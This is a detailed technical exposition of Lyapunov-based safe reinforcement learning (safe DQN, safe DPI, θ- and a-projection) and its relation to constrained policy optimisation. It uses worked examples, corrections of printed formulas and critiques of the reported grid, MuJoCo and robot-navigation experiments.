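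At 25 seconds per round, each small LP took about 7 milliseconds. That is long for a problem with four unknowns, and most of it was probably the overhead of calling a general solver. Checking pairs of actions directly should be far faster. The single LP could probably be faster too, because each of its 14,400 unknowns appears in at most five of its 3,600 equations, which a solver designed for sparse matrices can exploit. The appendix does not specify the hardware or the solver used for the single LP, so the ratio of six is weak evidence of how well-written versions of the two methods would compare.

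One reviewer of Chow and colleagues' paper still thought the algorithms needed a great deal of computation, even on a grid. The number of states is more of a problem than any single LP. Doubling the side of the grid quadruples the number of updates in each iteration, and continuous states require infinitely many. For continuous or very large state spaces, Chow and colleagues call the policy-update problem "numerically intractable", even when the number of actions is finite.

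The same reviewer points out that the updates require a known model of the environment. Computing W(x, a) requires the transition probabilities of every action, including actions the baseline never tries, so a faster LP solver would not remove the need for a model.

### The planning experiment

Chow and colleagues compared the quality of the policies on the 25-by-25 grid, again with known transition probabilities. The agent starts in one corner and must reach a goal at a random position along the opposite edge. Each move costs 1, reaching the goal earns 1,000, and the budget is the usual five visits to obstacles. The fraction of cells with obstacles ranged from 0 to 0.5, and the results are averages over 20 trials.

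The experiments compared safe policy iteration and safe value iteration with the Lagrangian method, the occupation-measure LP and four conservative algorithms (two rules, each run with both value iteration and policy iteration). The reference points were a policy that maximised the return without a budget and one that minimised harm. Every method started from the harm-minimising policy.

The first rule, the step-wise surrogate, divides the budget evenly over time, so here it limits the expected harm at the next step to 5/200 = 0.025. This makes the budget almost impossible to use. If the 5% of moves that are random go equally often to each of the four neighbours, a single neighbouring obstacle accounts for half of the limit, so the agent can deliberately step on it only about once in 76 visits. With three neighbouring obstacles, the chance of hitting one by accident is 0.0375, and no action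 meets the limit. If obstacles are placed independently and cover 30% of the grid, no action meets the limit in about 8% of the interior cells. The paper does not explain how the experiment handled these cells.

The other rule, the super-martingale surrogate of Gábor and Kalmár, replaces the constraint value with a more pessimistic function V:

V(x) = Σ_a π(a|x) max{ d0, d(x) + Σ_{x'} P(x'|x, a) V(x') }.

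V(x) is never below the true expected harm, so a policy with V(x0) ≤ d0 is feasible. The algorithm first finds the smallest possible V, then minimises task cost among the policies that achieve this minimum at every state. The agent therefore cannot accept a little more harm for a much shorter route, even when it has plenty of budget left.

| Method | Within budget? | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Four surrogate algorithms | Yes | Close to the harm-minimising start |
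| Safe policy iteration | Yes, at every density | Good at every density |
| Safe value iteration | Yes, at every density | Near-optimal with few obstacles, worse with more |
| Lagrangian method | Not at higher densities | Near-optimal in most settings |

Chow and colleagues attribute both the decline of safe value iteration and the Lagrangian method's constraint violations to numerical instability, but they do not identify its source. They plot the results as curves and give no numbers for the returns or the size of the violations.

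The paper also does not specify which auxiliary cost the two safe algorithms used in this experiment. The pseudocode calls for a solution of the unrestricted LP, but such a solution can block all progress. The paper's algorithms for unknown environments use a constant instead. The good results of safe policy iteration would be easier to explain if the planning experiment also used a constant.

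## What replaces the linear programs when there are too many states or no model?

Safe policy iteration solves a policy-update LP at every state and needs the transition probabilities of every action. Chow and colleagues drop both requirements in two learning algorithms, safe DQN and safe DPI. Neural networks estimate the values from experience, a formula replaces the auxiliary-cost LP, and the algorithms solve the update problem only at a sample of states. Another network then learns to imitate the solutions, so the agent has a policy for states outside the sample.

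### Learning the values from experience

A critic is a learned estimate of a value function. Here each critic takes a state x and an action a and estimates the expected total of some cost if the agent takes a at x and follows a given policy afterwards. Both algorithms train three critics:

- Q estimates the task cost.
- Q_D estimates the constraint cost under the baseline π_B.
- Q_T estimates how many steps are left in the run under the baseline.

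The step count matters because a constant auxiliary cost ε is charged once per step. The combined critic is therefore

Q_L(x, a) = Q_D(x, a) + ε Q_T(x, a).

With exact values, this equals d(x) + ε plus the average allowance at the next state. Its average under the baseline is L(x), so the safety condition at x becomes

Σ_a [π(a|x) − π_B(a|x)] Q_L(x, a) ≤ ε.

The critics also supply ε, which is still the unspent budget divided by the expected length of a run:

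ε = [d0 − Σ_a π_B(a|x0) Q_D(x0, a)] / Σ_a π_B(a|x0) Q_T(x0, a).

These algorithms don't need a known model to update the policy, although one reviewer of the paper concluded from the pseudocode that they do. The definition of Q_L contains the transition probabilities, but the critics learn Q_L from recorded outcomes, so the update never uses the probabilities themselves.

However, a critic can learn an action's harm only after the agent has tried it. In the three-state example, the harm-minimising baseline never takes "short", so it produces no data on the hazard H. Without a model, the agent has to enter H sometimes to find out how harmful it is.

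### One round of training

Safe DQN takes its name from the deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates Q for every action. It repeats the following steps:

1. Follow the baseline and store each step in a replay buffer, with its state, action, two costs and next state x'.
2. Draw a random batch of stored steps.
3. Solve the policy-update LP at each x' in the batch, using the current critics. Call the solution π'.
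4. Compute a target for each critic, equal to the cost just paid plus the critic's average estimate at x'. The average uses π_B for Q_D and Q_T, and π' for Q.
5. Adjust the critics towards their targets.
6. Train the policy network to reproduce π' on the batch.

At intervals, the policy network replaces the baseline π_B. Safe DPI also uses π_B in the target for Q, so it evaluates the current policy, as safe policy iteration does. Safe DQN is closer to safe value iteration. Safe DPI can also move the baseline only part of the way towards the new policy π', to (1 − α)π_B + απ' for some α between 0 and 1. The safety condition is linear in the action probabilities, so if π_B and π' both meet it, the mixture does too.

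As printed, the pseudocode for safe DPI would underestimate harm. It fits each critic by adjusting both sides of the Bellman equation at once to minimise their squared difference. When the next state is random, this pulls the values of the possible next states together. For instance, the delivery robot's hall leads to the crowd on half of its visits. The fitted harm would be 5/3 from the hall and 4/3 from the crowd, when the true value is 2 for both. With a budget of one bump, the robot would then choose the hall with probability 0.6 and cause 1.2 bumps on average. Holding the targets fixed during each fit avoids this, and the experiments probably did so, since they used separate target networks.

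Step 6 is a form of policy distillation. *Policy Distillation* (2015) brought the idea to reinforcement learning from model compression, in which a small "student" network learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher". Here the LP solutions act as the teacher. At each sampled state, the student π_φ minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence

½ D(π_φ‖m) + ½ D(π'‖m), where m = ½(π_φ + π') and D(p‖m) = Σ_a p(a) log[p(a)/m(a)].

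The divergence is zero only when the two policies agree.

With sampling, the batch size does not depend on the number of states, so the same procedure works when the state is an image. Sampling does not reduce computation on a small grid, however. In the experiments, ten training steps on batches of 128 followed each 100-step episode. That makes 1,280 update problems per episode, about twice the number of cells in the 25-by-25 grid. Over 20,000 episodes, there are about 26 million problems, which would take some 50 hours at the planning experiment's 7 milliseconds per LP. A reviewer asked how long safe DQN takes, but the paper gives running times only for the planning algorithms.

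### Replacing the LP with a one-dimensional search

For problems with many actions, the learning algorithms can use the smoothed update mentioned earlier, which adds an entropy term with weight τ > 0 to the objective:

minimise Σ_a π(a|x) [Q(x, a) + τ log π(a|x)]

subject to Σ_a [π(a|x) − π_B(a|x)] Q_L(x, a) ≤ ε.

Put a price λ ≥ 0 on the constraint. For a fixed λ, the agent minimises the sum of π(Q + λQ_L + τ log π) over the actions, with the probabilities adding up to one. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each probability must be the same constant:

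Q(x, a) + λQ_L(x, a) + τ[log π(a|x) + 1] = constant.

Solving for π gives the earlier formula, with Q_L in place of W:

π_λ(a|x) ∝ exp(−[Q(x, a) + λQ_L(x, a)]/τ).

Only λ remains unknown. Substituting π_λ back in shows that the best λ maximises

−τ log Σ_a exp(−[Q(x, a) + λQ_L(x, a)]/τ) − λ[Σ_a π_B(a|x) Q_L(x, a) + ε].

The derivative of this expression is the average of Q_L under π_λ, minus its average under π_B, minus ε. Unless the policy already meets the constraint at λ = 0, the best λ makes this derivative zero:

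Σ_a π_λ(a|x) Q_L(x, a) = Σ_a π_B(a|x) Q_L(x, a) + ε.

The appendix prints this condition with the sign error noted earlier. The error carries over to the next equation, which uses the substitution z = e^(−λ) and is meant to have a root between 0 and 1. With the printed signs, it normally has none. The factor multiplying each power of z should be Q_L(x, a) − Σ_b π_B(b|x) Q_L(x, b) − ε, where b runs over the actions.

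Increasing λ never increases the left side of the correct condition, because its derivative with respect to λ is −1/τ times the variance of Q_L under π_λ. A binary search can therefore find λ. If ε is positive, a solution always exists, because a large enough λ concentrates the policy on the actions with the lowest Q_L.

We can apply this to the earlier state with four actions, A to D, where the average allowance may be at most 0.4.

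| τ | λ | A | B | C | D | Average allowance | Task cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (exact LP) | 15 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.4 | 5.50 |
| 1 | 12.4 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.03 | 0.4 | 5.76 |
| 5 | 13.7 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.4 | 6.37 |

The task cost rises with τ, but the constraint holds in every row. The entropy term also gives the agent some data on every action. With exact values, a policy that uses both the constant ε and the entropy term is still provably feasible.

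### When the critics underestimate harm

The proof no longer applies once the critics are learned, because their estimates may not satisfy the inequality it starts from. In their 2019 paper, Chow and colleagues describe the earlier theory as covering finite, known CMDPs, with only empirical evaluation for larger or unknown ones. In the slides for his talk *Safety in Sequential Decision Making*, Chow lists as a limitation that the method is theoretically justified in MDPs "but not with function approximations".

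Suppose the critic in the three-state example always underestimates the harm from S by 0.05 for both actions. The error cancels when "short" is compared with "long", so that comparison is still correct. But the unspent budget looks 0.05 larger than it is, which makes ε too large. Starting from p = 0.1 with a budget of 0.4, the updates go as follows.

| Updates so far | p with exact values | p with the biased critic | Harm the biased critic reports |
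|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.275 | 0.225 |
| 2 | 0.325 | 0.363 | 0.313 |
| 3 | 0.363 | 0.406 | 0.356 |
| Limit | 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.4 |

The policy exceeds the budget at the third update and settles at p = 0.45, over budget by exactly the critic's error. The critic's estimate of the harm never exceeds the budget. The policy's task cost is 4.2, lower than the best feasible policy's 4.4, so the faulty run looks better when judged by task cost and estimated harm.

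The same error in the task-cost critic would do no damage, because adding a constant to every task cost at a state leaves the policy update unchanged. The harm estimate, however, has to be compared with a fixed number, d0. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025), which covers learning from a fixed dataset, argues more generally that a reward critic only needs to rank the actions correctly, while underestimating the safety cost can make the policy unsafe.

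Errors in the step-count critic can also loosen the bound on harm. If runs last 40 steps but Q_T is half its true value everywhere, ε is twice as large as it should be. If the new policy's runs also last 40 steps, the bound on its harm rises from d0 to d0 plus the unused budget.

Policy optimisation tends to favour actions whose harm the critic has underestimated, so random errors may not cancel out. *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that an estimate that is too low then becomes part of the target for earlier states and actions, so errors build up. Off-policy data, which other policies produced, make the problem worse. In the paper's experiments, a Lagrangian version of Soft Actor-Critic severely underestimated the cost and often failed to meet its constraint. Safe DQN is probably vulnerable to the same bias because, although it is not a Lagrangian method,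 it trains its critics on stored data with the same kind of update.

This problem persists. In *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, Li and Kooij (2026) attribute constraint violations in off-policy methods to biased cost estimates and exploration that ignores cost. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) adds an "intrinsic" cost to the estimate to counter the bias in high-cost regions. Its theory bounds the worst-case violation but does not rule violations out.

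A common remedy is to train several cost critics and use an upper confidence bound, the mean of their estimates plus k times their standard deviation. If the critics in the example average 0.05 too low with a standard deviation of 0.03, setting k = 2 adds 0.06 and lowers the limit on p to 0.39. *Don't Trade Off Safety* acknowledges that this extra caution leaves fewer policies to choose from. The correction also depends on the critics disagreeing, so if all of them are 0.05 too low, their standard deviation is zero and nothing is added.

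### Sampled states and imperfect imitation

Even with perfect critics, the algorithms do not enforce the safety condition at every state the new policy can reach. They solve the update problem only for states drawn from the buffer, and the policy network generalises from these to other states. In the experiments, a baseline stays in use for 50 episodes, during which the algorithm draws 64,000 stored steps. If a state accounts for one in 100,000 of those in the buffer, the algorithm has about a 53% chance of never drawing it in that time. The new policy might still visit that state often, for example if it takes a shortcut that the baseline avoids.

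In the original work on policy distillation, the teacher generates all the training runs. The paper contrasts this with DAgger, an imitation method in which the student generates some of the runs and so also trains on states it reaches itself. Safe DQN trains the student on states from the buffer, which earlier policies visited, so its imitation may be least accurate in states that only the new policy reaches.

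The imitation loss also treats safe and unsafe errors alike. Suppose the LP solution at S is p = 0.4, which uses the whole budget. A student with p = 0.35 is safe and one with p = 0.45 is not, but the Jensen–Shannon divergence is about 0.0013 for both. Other losses would behave differently. Czarnecki, Pascanu and colleagues (2019), in *Distilling Policy Distillation*, found that small changes in how distillation is formulated can drastically alter performance and even the objective the student optimises.

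The earlier bound for inexact inequalities also covers imitation errors. If the student moves a fraction δ of its probability at a state to other actions, the average Q_L there rises by at most δ times the gap between the highest and lowest Q_L at that state. With δ = 0.01 and a gap of one obstacle visit, the bound rises by one visit over a 100-step episode, which is the entire budget in half of the experiments below.

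### Learning on the grid

Chow and colleagues tested both algorithms on the 25-by-25 grid without giving them the transition probabilities. The agent observed either an image of the whole map or its position as a one-hot vector, which has a one for the current cell and zeros elsewhere. The budget was either one or five obstacle visits, so there were four versions of the task. Each network for one-hot observations was small, with hidden layers of 16, 64 and 32 units, while images required a convolutional network.

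The paper compared safe DQN and safe DPI with unconstrained DQN and DPI, and with Lagrangian versions of both whose multiplier was chosen by an extensive grid search. It reports that the safe algorithms learned to reach the goal with good returns, in some cases similar to those of the unconstrained algorithms. The Lagrangian versions often had lower returns, violated the budget more during training and were very sensitive to initialisation. With one-hot observations and a budget of five, they did not stay safe throughout training. Learning the multiplier by gradient ascent gave similar or worse results. The paper presents these results as curves, without numerical scores.

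These runs began with a randomised baseline that might not be feasible, so the safety proof does not cover their start. Chow and colleagues report that once an algorithm had found a safe policy, its later policies stayed safe.

If the baseline exceeds the budget, the formula gives a negative ε. The safety condition then requires the new policy to lower the average Q_L at every state by at least |ε|. A policy that met this condition would be feasible even though the baseline was not, because L(x0) still equals d0 and the proof can still apply the inequality repeatedly. But no policy can meet it at a state where the baseline already takes the action with the lowest Q_L.

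For instance, suppose the three-state baseline has p = 0.5, which exceeds the budget by 0.1. Then ε = −0.05, and the condition at S requires p ≤ 0.45. The conditions at H and G cannot hold, because the agent has no choice there. If the algorithm ignores them, p falls to 0.45, then 0.425, and approaches 0.4 without reaching it. Replacing the negative ε with zero would be worse, since the agent could then stay at p = 0.5 indefinitely. The paper does not explain what the algorithms do in this case.

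The later policies stayed safe, as the theory predicts for exact values, which suggests that the approximation errors were small on this task. But their safety is hard to verify from the curves, which average 20 trials, so a curve below the budget can include individual runs above it. Each baseline also lasts for only 50 episodes. If obstacle visits follow a Poisson distribution with a mean of one, the average over 50 episodes has a standard error of about 0.14, so a policy that exceeds its budget by a tenth would be hard to tell apart from a safe one.

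Safe DQN's results were less favourable in a later experiment. Jeddi, Dehghani and Shafieezadeh (2021), in *Lyapunov-based uncertainty-aware safe reinforcement learning*, ran it on a similar grid, with the same two budgets, both kinds of observation and the same training schedule. It reached a safe policy only at the end of training. The same happened on a 16-by-16 grid with eight moving obstacles and a budget of ten, where the agent could see only part of the map.

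Jeddi and colleagues were promoting a rival method, which adds a memory and a network that predicts violations. They report that it was safe from the earliest episodes. They point out that safe DQN needs a feasible policy to start from, but they do not say whether they gave it one. An infeasible start would explain early violations in both sets of experiments. Neither paper reports a learning run that began from a policy known to be feasible, which is the only case the safety proof covers.

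## What replaces the linear programs when actions are continuous?

Safe DQN and safe DPI give every action its own probability, so they work only when the number of actions is finite. A robot's joint accepts any torque within a range. Its policy is then a probability density over actions, and the update problem becomes

minimise ∫ π(a|x) Q(x, a) da

subject to ∫ [π(a|x) − π_B(a|x)] Q_L(x, a) da ≤ ε at every state x.

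The unknown at each state is now a probability density over actions. Each safety condition contains an integral over all actions, which usually has no closed form when Q_L is a neural network. The states are continuous too, so there are infinitely many conditions.

Chow and colleagues proposed two methods for continuous actions in their 2019 preprint. A revised version, *Safe Policy Learning for Continuous Control* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2020), appeared at a robotics conference. The first method, θ-projection, adjusts the policy network's parameters θ so that a single averaged safety condition holds. The second, a-projection, corrects each action just before the agent takes it.

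Both methods build on policy gradient algorithms, which represent the policy as a network π_θ and move θ in the direction that lowers the task cost. The two algorithms used are PPO, which learns from runs of the current policy, and deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), which can also reuse old data from a replay buffer.

Neither method needs the auxiliary-cost LP, because both use the earlier constant for discounted problems,

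ε = (1 − γ)(d0 − D_{π_B}(x0)).

With this constant, the harm critic Q_D is enough to compare actions, so the step-count critic is no longer necessary.

### θ-projection: one averaged condition

Let θ_B be the baseline's parameters and Δ = θ − θ_B the change to them. If Δ is small, the average of Q_D at state x rises by about b(x)ᵀΔ. Here b(x) is the gradient of that average with respect to θ, which an algorithm can estimate from sampled actions. The integral disappears, and the safety condition becomes linear in Δ:

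b(x)ᵀΔ ≤ ε at every state x.

There are still infinitely many conditions. In principle only the state with the largest b(x)ᵀΔ matters, but this maximum is not differentiable in Δ, and Chow and colleagues expected that to make gradient descent unstable. They therefore average b(x) over the states the baseline visits, which leaves one condition, bᵀΔ ≤ ε.

They also linearise the task cost, with gradient g, and add a penalty for moving far from the baseline:

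minimise gᵀΔ + (β/2) ΔᵀHΔ subject to bᵀΔ ≤ ε.

The matrix H comes from the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two policies agree and grows as they move apart. H contains the second derivatives of its average over visited states, and β sets the weight of the penalty. Putting a price λ on the condition and setting the derivative to zero gives

Δ = −(1/β) H⁻¹(g + λb), with λ = (−βε − gᵀH⁻¹b)₊ / (bᵀH⁻¹b),

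where (z)₊ means z if z is positive and zero otherwise. One price for the whole policy replaces a linear program at every state.

In both versions of the paper, the pseudo-code's formula for b uses the task-cost critic where it should use the harm critic. If implemented as printed, b would equal g. The numerator of λ could then never be positive for a feasible baseline, so harm would not affect the update to θ. Harm would affect only the last step of the algorithm, which corrects individual actions as a-projection does.

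### The same condition in CPO

Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) is an earlier method that reaches this condition without Lyapunov functions. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, start from the advantage A_D(x, a) = Q_D(x, a) − D_{π_B}(x), the extra harm from taking action a once and then returning to the baseline. CPO looks for the policy with the best estimated return, subject to

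D_{π_B}(x0) + E[A_D(x, a)]/(1 − γ) ≤ d0

and an average KL divergence of at most δ. The expectation takes actions from the new policy but states from the baseline's runs, with a visit at step t weighted by γ^t. The set of policies within the KL limit is called the trust region.

CPO's constraint is the Lyapunov condition at each state, averaged over the same visits. The new policy's average Q_D minus the baseline's is the average advantage, so the averaged condition is E[A_D] ≤ ε. Substituting the formula for ε and dividing by 1 − γ gives CPO's constraint, so the two are equivalent even before linearisation.

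Chow and colleagues conclude that CPO, without its line search, is a special case of θ-projection. The result can also be read as a limitation of θ-projection, because averaging the conditions removes L from the algorithm. The safety proof then no longer applies, since it needs the inequality to hold at every state.

### What averaging loses

Suppose an agent starts at S and moves to a state M with probability p. Otherwise the run ends. At M, the agent has probability q of taking a risky action that causes one unit of harm. The baseline has p = q = 0.1, so its expected harm is 0.01, and the budget is 0.2. There is no discounting.

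Under the baseline's values, reaching M has a harm of 0.1 and the risky action has a harm of 1. The policy with p = q = 1 therefore raises the average harm by 0.9 · 0.1 = 0.09 at S and by 0.9 · 1 = 0.9 at M.

| | Weighted by the baseline's visits | Weighted by the new policy's visits |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline's harm | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Rise at S | 1 · 0.09 = 0.09 | 1 · 0.09 = 0.09 |
| Rise at M | 0.1 · 0.9 = 0.09 | 1 · 0.9 = 0.90 |
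| Total | 0.19 | 1.00 |

The policy passes the averaged test with a score of 0.19, although its true harm is 1, five times the budget. The test gives M a weight of only 0.1 because the baseline seldom goes there, but the new policy always does. Weighting by the new policy's visits would give the exact total, but an algorithm cannot know those visits before it runs the policy.

The separate tests at each state rule this policy out. The baseline's runs last 1.1 steps on average, so ε is 0.19/1.1, or about 0.173. The rise of 0.9 at M is far above ε. The largest values that pass are q ≈ 0.27 and p ≈ 0.73, which together cause a harm of exactly 0.2.

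### How small steps contain the gap

In this example, the averaged test underestimates the harm by the change in p times the change in q. When both rise from 0.1 to 1, the error is 0.9 · 0.9 = 0.81. When each changes by only 0.1, the error is 0.01. The algorithm also measures the harm again after each update, so the errors do not accumulate. The next table limits each change to 0.1.

| Updates so far | p = q | Harm the averaged test predicts | True harm |
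|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | – | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.2025 |

The policy still goes over budget, but by 0.0025 instead of 0.8.

CPO limits the KL divergence rather than the probabilities. The jump to p = q = 1 has a divergence of log 10, about 2.3, at both states. With δ = 0.01, an update that changes both equally can raise them only to about 0.145. However, CPO also averages the divergence over the baseline's visits, so the limit is loosest at states the baseline rarely visits. If p stays fixed, q can rise to about 0.27 in one update.

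For the general case, Achiam and colleagues prove that the new policy's harm is at most

d0 + √(2δ) γ A_max/(1 − γ)²,

where A_max is the largest average advantage, in absolute value, that the new policy has at any state. This bound is very loose when γ is close to one. If γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and A_max = 0.1, the second term is about 140.

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (CPO) also derives an update that would keep every policy within budget, given exact values. The update adds a term to the constraint that grows with the square root of the KL divergence. With γ near one, this term is so steep that the policy would hardly move, so CPO leaves it out and limits the size of each step instead. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) accordingly describes CPO as bounding the size of the worst violation at each update.

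In practice, CPO linearises the objective and constraint, then uses a line search to shorten its step until the sampled estimates satisfy the constraint. If a policy goes so far over budget that no step in the trust region can satisfy the linearised constraint, CPO takes a recovery step that only lowers harm.

Achiam and colleagues tested CPO on simulated robots that had to run in a circle without leaving a safe zone, or gather apples without touching bombs. With the simplest robot, harm settled almost exactly at the limit, while a Lagrangian method often overshot or undershot it. On one task, the Lagrangian method stayed roughly within the limit until the robot learned to run, around iteration 350, and then harm spiked because the multiplier could not rise fast enough. CPO's results relied partly on an extra safety margin in most tasks, which added the estimated probability of soon entering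 an unsafe state to the harm being limited. Without this margin, CPO came close to satisfying the constraint, but less reliably.

Later methods keep this structure. C-TRPO, a 2025 method by Milosevic and colleagues, builds the constraint into the distance measure that defines the trust region. According to *CSPO* (2026), C-TRPO still needs a recovery step for policies that turn out to be unsafe.

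### a-projection: correcting each action

The alternative to averaging is to enforce the safety condition at each state as the agent reaches it. The idea comes from *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018), which added a "safety layer" to the end of a policy network. The layer predicts how an action will change a measurable quantity, such as the distance to a wall, over the next step. If the predicted value breaks a limit, the layer replaces the action with the nearest one that meets it. The prediction is linear in the action, with coefficients from a network trained beforehand on 1,000 episodes of random actions per task.

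This layer suits systems where one or a few actions can correct the danger in time. Dalal and colleagues acknowledge that the goal may be intractable when actions have long-term effects. Chow and colleagues extend the layer to such effects by using the Lyapunov condition as the limit, because Q_L already includes expected future harm.

Suppose the network proposes the action π_θ(x), where the baseline would take π_B(x). The Lyapunov safety layer solves

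minimise ½‖a − π_θ(x)‖² subject to Q_L(x, a) − Q_L(x, π_B(x)) ≤ ε.

Let g be the gradient of Q_L with respect to the action, at the baseline's action. Linearising around that action turns the condition into gᵀ(a − π_B) ≤ ε, with x left out for brevity. The solution then takes three steps:

1. Put a price λ ≥ 0 on the condition and set the derivative with respect to a to zero. This gives a − π_θ + λg = 0, or a = π_θ − λg.
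2. If π_θ already meets the condition, λ is zero and the action does not change.
3. Otherwise the corrected action meets the condition exactly, so gᵀ(π_θ − π_B) − λgᵀg = ε. Solve this for λ.

Together these give

a = π_θ − λg, with λ = (gᵀ(π_θ − π_B) − ε)₊ / gᵀg.

For example, suppose π_B = (0, 0), π_θ = (1, 1), g = (2, 0) and ε = 0.5. The proposed action would raise expected harm by 2, four times the limit. The multiplier is λ = (2 − 0.5)/4 = 0.375, so the corrected action is (1, 1) − 0.375 · (2, 0) = (0.25, 1). This action raises expected harm by 2 · 0.25 = 0.5, which is exactly the limit. The second component stays at 1 because g is zero in that direction.

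The 2019 preprint gives a = π_θ + λg. With the plus sign, the layer would change an unsafe proposal to (1.75, 1) and raise harm by 3.5. The published version and the original formula by Dalal and colleagues both have a minus sign.

### Where the linear correction falls short

The published version also adds a mixing parameter η between 0 and 1, which moves the target from the network's proposal towards the baseline:

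a = (1 − η)π_θ + ηπ_B − λg, with λ = ((1 − η)gᵀ(π_θ − π_B) − ε)₊ / gᵀg.

Setting η = 0 gives the earlier formula. Mixing helps because the linear approximation is accurate only near the baseline's action. Suppose the true rise in harm is 2a₁ + a₂², where a₁ and a₂ are the components of the action. Its gradient at (0, 0) is (2, 0), as in the example, but the corrected action (0.25, 1) raises harm by 1.5, three times the limit. With η = 0.5 the layer chooses (0.25, 0.5), which lowers the rise to 0.75, still above the limit of 0.5. The paper gives no rule for choosing an η small enough for the policy to learn quickly and large enough to keep it safe.

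The derivation assumes a deterministic policy, but the experiments used Gaussian policies, which add exploration noise. If the layer corrects only the mean, a sampled action can violate the condition even when the mean satisfies it.

The layer can also interfere with learning. In the example, any proposal (t, 1) with t above 0.25 becomes (0.25, 1). Small changes in t then don't change the action, so a gradient passed back through the layer contains no information about t. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) calls this "action aliasing" and finds it more damaging when the layer is part of the policy than when it is part of the environment. One remedy is to penalise unsafe proposals. Chow and colleagues present training through the layer as an advantage of their method, but their pseudo-code updates the network with an ordinary gradient step and projects afterwards.

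The layer also increases memory use, because it needs the baseline's action. The baseline is the previous policy with its own layer, which in turn needs the policy before it. Sikchi and colleagues point out that storage therefore grows with every iteration unless the algorithm distils the corrected policy into a single network.

Still, a-projection applies a test at every state the agent reaches, even if the baseline rarely went there. In the example with S and M, it would apply the test every time the agent visited M. The test's accuracy depends on the harm critic, which is likely to be least accurate at states the baseline rarely visited.

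### The safeguard update

Because of these errors, either projection can produce a policy that exceeds the budget. Chow and colleagues then switch to a safeguard update that ignores the task and only lowers harm:

θ_{k+1} = θ_k − α_sg ∇_θ D_{π_θ}(x0), with the gradient taken at θ_k.

A large step size α_sg brings the policy back quickly but can make it too cautious. The safeguard resembles CPO's recovery step and has the same limitation. The algorithm uses the safeguard only after finding a policy unsafe, and by then the agent has usually run that policy to collect the data.

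They also suggest aiming for a smaller budget, d0(1 − δ), where δ is now a safety margin. In the last table, a margin of 10% would lower the target to 0.18. The fourth update would then stop at p = q = 0.425, with a true harm of about 0.181, which is inside the real budget of 0.2.

### Tests on simulated robots

Chow and colleagues tested both projections, each with DDPG and with PPO, on four tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator. The tasks use HalfCheetah (a two-legged runner), Point (a simple moving mass) and Ant (a four-legged robot).

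| Task | Aim | Harm | Steps per episode | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah-Safe | run fast | steps with speed above 1 | 200 | 50 |
| Point-Circle | follow a circle of radius 15 | steps more than 2.5 from the centre line | 65 | 7 |
| Point-Gather | collect 2 apples | bombs touched, out of 8 | 15 | 4 (DDPG), 2 (PPO) |
| Ant-Gather | collect 8 apples | bombs touched, out of 8 | up to 500 | 10 (DDPG), 5 (PPO) |

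In the reported experiments, the Lyapunov algorithms quickly brought harm below the budget and kept it stable. Plain DDPG and PPO exceeded the budget, and the Lagrangian versions hovered around it. The curves show averages over ten random seeds with a band of one standard deviation, so, as in the grid experiments, they can hide unsafe runs.

In many cases, a-projection learned faster and violated the constraint less than θ-projection. DDPG usually learned faster than PPO, while PPO controlled harm better. The Lagrangian method was not always worse than the Lyapunov methods. On Point-Circle with DDPG it earned a much higher return but violated the constraint more often, and with PPO it did about as well as they did.

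The two Gather tasks are weaker tests of safety than they look, because touching a bomb also lowers the reward, so even an agent that ignores the budget has a reason to avoid bombs. And if each of the eight bombs counts only once, no DDPG agent could exceed the budget of ten on Ant-Gather.

Chow and colleagues compared a-projection with their own PPO version of θ-projection instead of CPO, partly to avoid the computation for CPO's line search. The line search is the part of CPO that checks the constraint before accepting an update, so the results don't show how a-projection compares with CPO as Achiam and colleagues designed it.

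The search for each algorithm covered learning rates, batch sizes and other settings, including whether to use the safeguard. The paper reports the setting with the best combination of return and constraint satisfaction for each algorithm, but not which of these settings used the safeguard. On hardware, every run in such a search would count as training, including the unsafe ones.

Sikchi and colleagues later ran a-projection and the original CPO on the 12 tasks of Safety Gym, for 20 million steps each. They wrote their own version of a-projection because Chow and colleagues' code was unavailable. On the eight tasks with the two simpler robots, an average of 49% of the policies run during training were over budget with a-projection, compared with 55% with CPO and 53% with a Lagrangian version of PPO. The figures for a-projection ranged from 12% to 98%. On the task with 98%, even training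 only to reduce harm did not produce a safe policy.

On the other four tasks, which used a four-legged robot, neither a-projection nor CPO ran any unsafe policies, but both learned very little, with returns below 2% of unconstrained PPO's. Sikchi and colleagues attribute most of the safety of both methods to backing out of bad updates, rather than to the projections. Faults in their version of a-projection could account for some of its violations, but not for CPO's similar record.

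### Robot navigation

Chow and colleagues also trained a robot to drive to a goal 5 to 10 metres away, without a map or an initial view of the goal. The robot sensed the goal's relative position and the distance to obstacles in 64 directions, up to 5 metres away, and controlled its forward and turning speeds. Harm was the total impact energy of its collisions, so the robot could brush against a wall but not ram it. They trained it in a simulated environment of 22 by 18 metres, with noisy sensors and motion. The results cover 50 runs.

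An episode counted as a success if the robot reached the goal before it used up the harm budget of 100. The Lyapunov methods succeeded more often than both plain DDPG, which collided more, and the Lagrangian version, whose results varied more between runs. Even so, all the methods ended training with average harm above the budget. Chow and colleagues blame approximation errors and randomness, and suggest the budget may have been too strict.

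The scale of that budget is unclear. According to the appendix, each step in contact with an obstacle adds the robot's speed divided by 100 to the harm, and an episode has 100 steps. At the robot's top speed of 7 km/h, or about 1.9 metres per second, constant contact would add up to only about 2. The plotted harm must therefore use some other scale.

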